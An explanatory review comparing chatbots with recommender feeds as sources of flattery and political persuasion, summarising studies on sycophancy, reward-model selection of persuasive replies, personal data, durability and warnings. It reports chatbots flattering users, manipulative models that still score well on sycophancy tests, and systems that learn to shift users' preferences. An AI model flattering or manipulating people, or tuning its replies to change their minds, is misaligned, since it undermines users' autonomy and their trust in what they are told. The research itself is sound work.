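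Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are the obvious place to look for compulsive use. Fang and colleagues cite estimates that one of them, Character.AI, handles 20,000 queries a second, and that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT. These figures measure how much people use the apps, not whether they do so from compulsion or enjoyment. People also use general chatbots for companionship. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' experiment had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, most of them through a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

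The most important result for training is that people's first impressions of the warm versions were misleading. Companies usually collect ratings after a single exchange, when a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage. A company that trained on those ratings would choose more warmth than its users turn out to want.

### Reasons to expect something different

Chatbot companies have reasons not to maximize engagement the way feeds did. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price brings in no extra money by chatting for another hour, and every reply uses computing power that the company pays for. The company does best if she gets what she needs quickly and renews. Advertising changes this, because each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. But a company that sells subscriptions still benefits when people come back, and a user may renew just because she feels understood.

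Users are better protected from flattery when they use chatbots for work. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether her code runs, so a chatbot that praises her mistakes will lose her to a competitor. Someone asking whether to leave her husband has no such check. By 2025, non-work messages made up more than 70% of all messages to ChatGPT on consumer accounts, mostly because existing users had changed how they used it.

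Companies can also reduce sycophancy when they look for it. OpenAI removed the worst of it from GPT-4o within days, and its published rules for its models prohibit flattering users. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a lower score on a sycophancy test is only moderately reassuring, since the manipulative models in the simulated study often scored no worse than they had before the training. Another concern is that chatbots were becoming warmer until recently. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10.

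The most hopeful finding is that people came to like the reserved versions more over the month, which suggests that a company could satisfy its users without flattering them if it measured satisfaction later. OpenAI has promised to do something like this. Measuring later would probably reduce flattery, but it would also mean rewarding a model for effects on users that take weeks to appear. Simulated recommenders given that kind of long-term reward learned to change their users' preferences, so a company that adopts it would need to check whether its users are more satisfied because the chatbot got better or because they now expect less of it.

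## Whether chatbots can influence people more than feeds have

Training on users' approval can make a chatbot flattering without anyone intending it. People can also instruct a chatbot to change minds, and forecasts about how persuasive AI could become have been bold. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

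People cite the history of recommender systems both as a reason to worry that chatbots will influence people more than feeds have and as a reason to doubt it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, explain that research on how feeds may shape what people want has led to worries about personalized chatbots. Doubters point to the measured effects of feeds, most of which were small. Even Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who report some of the largest persuasion effects so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, concede that limited attention and existing attitudes have made lasting changes of opinion rare, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

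### Choosing posts and writing arguments

A chatbot can write an answer to a person's particular doubt about the minimum wage, while a recommender can only show her a video that someone has already made. The chatbot also has better information about the doubt, because she types it, whereas a feed has to infer it from a skipped video. And a conversation keeps her on one subject for several minutes.

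Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much more a conversation persuades people than a written message does. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a language model instructed to argue for it. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written.

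The conversation moved people 2.9 points further than the message did with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. Those gains are 41% and 52% of the message's effect, so the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Around two thirds of the effect came from reading one side's case, which a feed could also deliver if people stopped to read it. The rest may come from the extra time people spent rather than from the back-and-forth, since 200 words take about a minute to read and the conversations lasted nine times as long.

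### What made the models persuasive

The same experiments separately tested several factors that might make a model persuasive. The table shows how each factor changed the model's effect on agreement, in points out of 100, and the share of its factual claims that were accurate.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 | – |
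| Training a reward model to pick persuasive replies, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 points (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
| Data about the person | +0.4 | – |

A dash means there is no single figure. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but had different post-training, so ordinary commercial training increased persuasiveness more than making the model ten times larger probably would. OpenAI may not have intended this increase.

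The reward model works much like a recommender. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict a person's final attitude from the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the best prediction:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_{12}\}} \hat{A}(h, y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a draft reply, and $\hat{A}$ is the predicted final agreement. A feed predicts clicks and replies, because platforms log those and rarely ask users what they believe. This system learned from people who stated their attitude before and after each conversation.

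Reward modelling raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model can run on a laptop, so the main constraint on training a persuasive model is data. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts with persuasion scores to train such a model.

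The 2025 experiments compared eight persuasion strategies for chatbots, and giving people a lot of information worked best. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Listening first and then arguing, as human canvassers do, worked worse than just telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and so did appealing to the person's own moral values.

Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, according to a language model with web search whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and the chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. Falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.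 The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

### Champions and canvassers

Testing Altman's forecast requires comparing chatbots with people who are good at persuading. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader, in text conversations about ten British policy questions. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

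The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try. The researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

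| Persuader | Shift in agreement, points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them how much each of their conversations had persuaded people and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two studies, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

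The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The models are therefore more persuasive than humans in this setting because they write more, with little sign that they argue better line by line. Real chatbots have no speed limit, so people who use them still face this advantage. But the result also suggests that some of the gap comes from the rules, which barred the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of ready answers might do better. Canvassers' experience may also help them less in a text chat than at a front door.

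The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports another pair of experiments, in which conversations with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that changes opinions a great deal may do little to change what people do, and vice versa.

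### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. For the 2026 study, researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments in September, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

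An effect that shrank by 60% every month would be down to about 1% after five months, but here about 15% remained after a median of ten months. The two figures come from different people and models, but they suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part stays. That lasting part also makes it unlikely that participants were just pleasing the researchers, since few would remember which answer to give ten months later.

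In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested something probably harder to change: whom people want to win an election. They randomly assigned voters in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, conversations of about six minutes shifted preferences by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. A summary of the election study reports that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the experiments can't show what would happen during a campaign. The models also spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when told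 to be truthful.

Chatbots can also change how people feel about the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Afterward, the first group was 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans (0.46 SD). A week later the effect was about 0.15 SD, or roughly 3 points. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which also used chatbots that spoke for a partisan group, the main effects were gone at a follow-up more than two weeks later.

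### Whether personal data adds anything

Recommender systems get their power from data about individuals, so one might expect chatbots to do the same. The best-known evidence comes from a debate experiment in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). People debated online against another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education, ethnicity and political affiliation.

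According to the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who debated GPT-4 when it had this data had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated humans. The paper also reports that when GPT-4 and humans weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. This is the same result expressed as a probability, since odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of 1.81/2.81, or 0.64.

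The 81% gain compares GPT-4 given personal data with human persuaders, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Many readers attribute it to the data alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and bases its design on that reading. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* misreported "64.4% of the time" as "64.4% more persuasive". Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not significant (p = 0.31 in the preprint). This doesn't establish that the data made the difference, because the interval around the 81% is wide (26% to 161%) and the two results may not differ significantly from each other.

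To isolate the effect of personal data, researchers have to give it at random to otherwise identical chatbots. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did this in three ways: they added the person's initial attitude and reasons to the instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. No method gained as much as 1 point.

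There are two likely reasons why the gain is so small. First, someone who spends nine minutes explaining her views has already told the chatbot most of what matters, so knowing her age and party adds little. Second, the researchers assigned the issue at random, whereas personal data helps a recommender mainly in choosing what to show each person. A system that could pick the one subject on which each voter was wavering might gain much more from personal data, but none of these studies tested that.

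Personalizing a message with wrong data can be worse than not personalizing it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) describes two studies of written appeals for donations. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both. A message that misjudges its reader can put her off, whereas a feed loses only a second of her attention when it guesses wrong.

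*Tailored to you* tested the effect of giving a chatbot personal data outside politics. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But the kind of personalization somewhat affected what people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

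Every participant used a chatbot, so the study measured the effect of repeated use as a change over time, with no untreated group for comparison. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.3 SD but ended up with about 330, so they could easily have missed small effects of personalization.

A chatbot's memory may affect its relationship with a user more than the strength of its arguments. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, as Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, chatbots that remembered earlier conversations were no more appealing and made no difference to people's emotional health, but people saw them more as a friend than as a tool. Messages from people we know can be unusually effective, so a chatbot that has become a friend might persuade better than an unfamiliar one, though persuasion experiments so far have mostly used unfamiliar chatbots.

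### Chatbots beside feeds

The next table puts the chatbot experiments beside the four main experiments on feeds and recommended videos.

| Intervention | Time | Compared with | Outcome | Effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Facebook (Guess) | About six weeks before the average survey | Usual ranking | Dislike of the other party | Under 0.03 SD | – |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi) | One week | Usual ranking | Warmth toward the other party, 0–100 | +2.1 a day later | – |
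| Switching on X's algorithm (Gauthier) | About seven weeks | Chronological feed | Policy and news questions combined | 0.12 SD to the right | – |
| Slanted video recommendations (Liu) | About 23 minutes | Balanced recommendations | Views on guns or the minimum wage | None in 10 of 12 comparisons | – |
| Chat about a policy, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9 minutes | No persuasive chat | Agreement, 0–100 | +9.4 on average | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
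| Chat about a policy, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14 minutes | Non-political chat | Agreement, 0–100 | +12.9 | +1.9 after 5–10 months |
| Chat for a candidate, Lin and colleagues | About 6 minutes | Random assignment to a candidate | US candidate preference, 0–100 | Nearly 4 | About a third left after a month |
| Debate with GPT-4 that has personal data, Salvi and colleagues | One short debate | Human opponent | Odds of higher agreement | +81% | – |
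| Chat about Republicans' views, *Synthetic Contact* | 5 minutes | Chat about cats and dogs | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | +9.75 | About +3 after a week |

A dash means there is no later measurement to compare. Per minute, the conversations appear to influence people far more than the feeds do, but several differences exaggerate the gap.

People in the chatbot experiments were paid to talk about a subject the researchers chose, whereas people scroll through a feed as they please and can ignore any post. The feed results are also averages over everyone assigned to a feed, including people who hardly looked at it, while the chatbot results cover only people who had a conversation.

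The studies also measure different outcomes. If a conversation shifts agreement with one policy by 10 points without affecting opinions on others, an index averaging ten equally weighted policies moves by 1 point. Gauthier and colleagues combined several questions that nobody had argued with participants about, so even a small shift in their measure required more influence.

The largest problem is that the experiments used different kinds of comparison groups. The feed experiments compared two ways of ranking a feed, and both groups saw politics, whereas most of the chatbot experiments compared a one-sided argument with no argument. The chatbot equivalent of a change in ranking would be a comparison of two chatbots that both discuss politics but differ in some setting. Hackenburg and colleagues made several such comparisons in 2025 and found differences mostly between 0.5 and 3.5 points.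 These are still large for a few minutes' exposure, but well below 10 points.

The two most comparable experiments in the table both measured warmth toward the other party. The five-minute chat had more than four times the effect of a week with fewer hostile posts, but a week later its effect had fallen to about 3 points, close to that of the changed feed. The chat experiment included only Democrats, who had to complete the chat, whereas Piccardi's participants used X as usual.

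### Getting people to talk

Someone trying to influence an election has to reach people as well as persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In one experiment, 5,198 Americans talked with a chatbot about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, watched a teacher make the case in a three-minute video, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support for the lower rate by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, with three issues and a newer model, the chatbot did no better than campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

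This seems to contradict the victory over the debaters, probably because Chen and colleagues tested a weak version of what chatbots can do. Their chatbot used the canvassers' approach of listening and building rapport, which the 2025 experiments had found makes chatbots less persuasive. It also typed about 258 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply.

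The evidence on exposure doesn't depend on the chatbot's quality. An ad on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to take part in a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If those 73 moved by 13 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad would be about 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote won by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video ads. But they assume that chatbots keep all of their experimental effect in the real world and that ads keep only 1%, the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. At the median guess of 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7. Showing an ad costs about 5 cents, while getting someone to have a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68. If both kept the same share of their effect, the chatbot would cost roughly 48 to 74 times as much per vote. People who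 choose to talk probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so the true ratio should lie between that and the paper's estimate.

### The case that chatbots go beyond the record

The cost of reaching people is a problem for a campaign that has to find them and coax them into a conversation, but much less so for companies that run chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to those chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies in which conversations with chatbots shifted political views, and in one of them the chatbots had not been told to persuade anyone. A political lean in a popular chatbot's ordinary answers would reach its users at no extra cost, much as a change to a feed's ranking formula does.

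People who believe in superhuman persuasion can also point to the data chatbots could learn from. Companies that run feeds have more than a decade of data on what people click. A chatbot company that asked its users what they thought before and after some conversations could train directly on changes of mind, as was done with the reward model. That method improved even small models. The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that routine updates can have a similar effect even when no one intends it.

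Participants' own judgement did little to protect them from false claims in these experiments. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

The largest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. One 14-minute conversation left a shift of 1.9 points after most of a year. If five conversations in a year each left as much, and the effects added up, the total would be nearly 10 points. It would probably be smaller, because someone who already agrees has less room to move, but nobody has measured it. The researchers name it as a question for future work.

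### The case that they don't

A skeptic could argue from the history of feeds that this kind of extrapolation is unreliable. Recommenders easily changed people in simulations, but real ones mostly had small effects on attitudes. Research on chatbot persuasion is still at the stage of controlled demonstrations. If only 14% of the 13-point effect remained, in line with the experts' median discount, the effect would be about 1.8 points immediately after a conversation and less a month later.

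Chatbots also persuade by less sinister means than many people feared. They move people by making many relevant claims, which a newspaper or an informed friend could also supply. Using personal data adds about half a point. Anyone can offer information from the other side, and if rival campaigns use the same models, some of their effects should cancel out. How much influence AI adds depends on what it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so an accurate chatbot could leave people better informed.

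Warnings may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before a conversation with a persuasive model reduced the model's influence on the participants who read it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar reduction when people learned beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. The researchers in that case used 60 policy questions chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them.

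The content of the warning seems to matter. Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that admitted to being an AI and one that claimed to be human (0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033). An "AI-generated" label alone may therefore have little effect, while a statement of the chatbot's purpose may have more. But Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds. Disclosure also requires someone willing to make it, and a company may not know that training has made its model lean one way.
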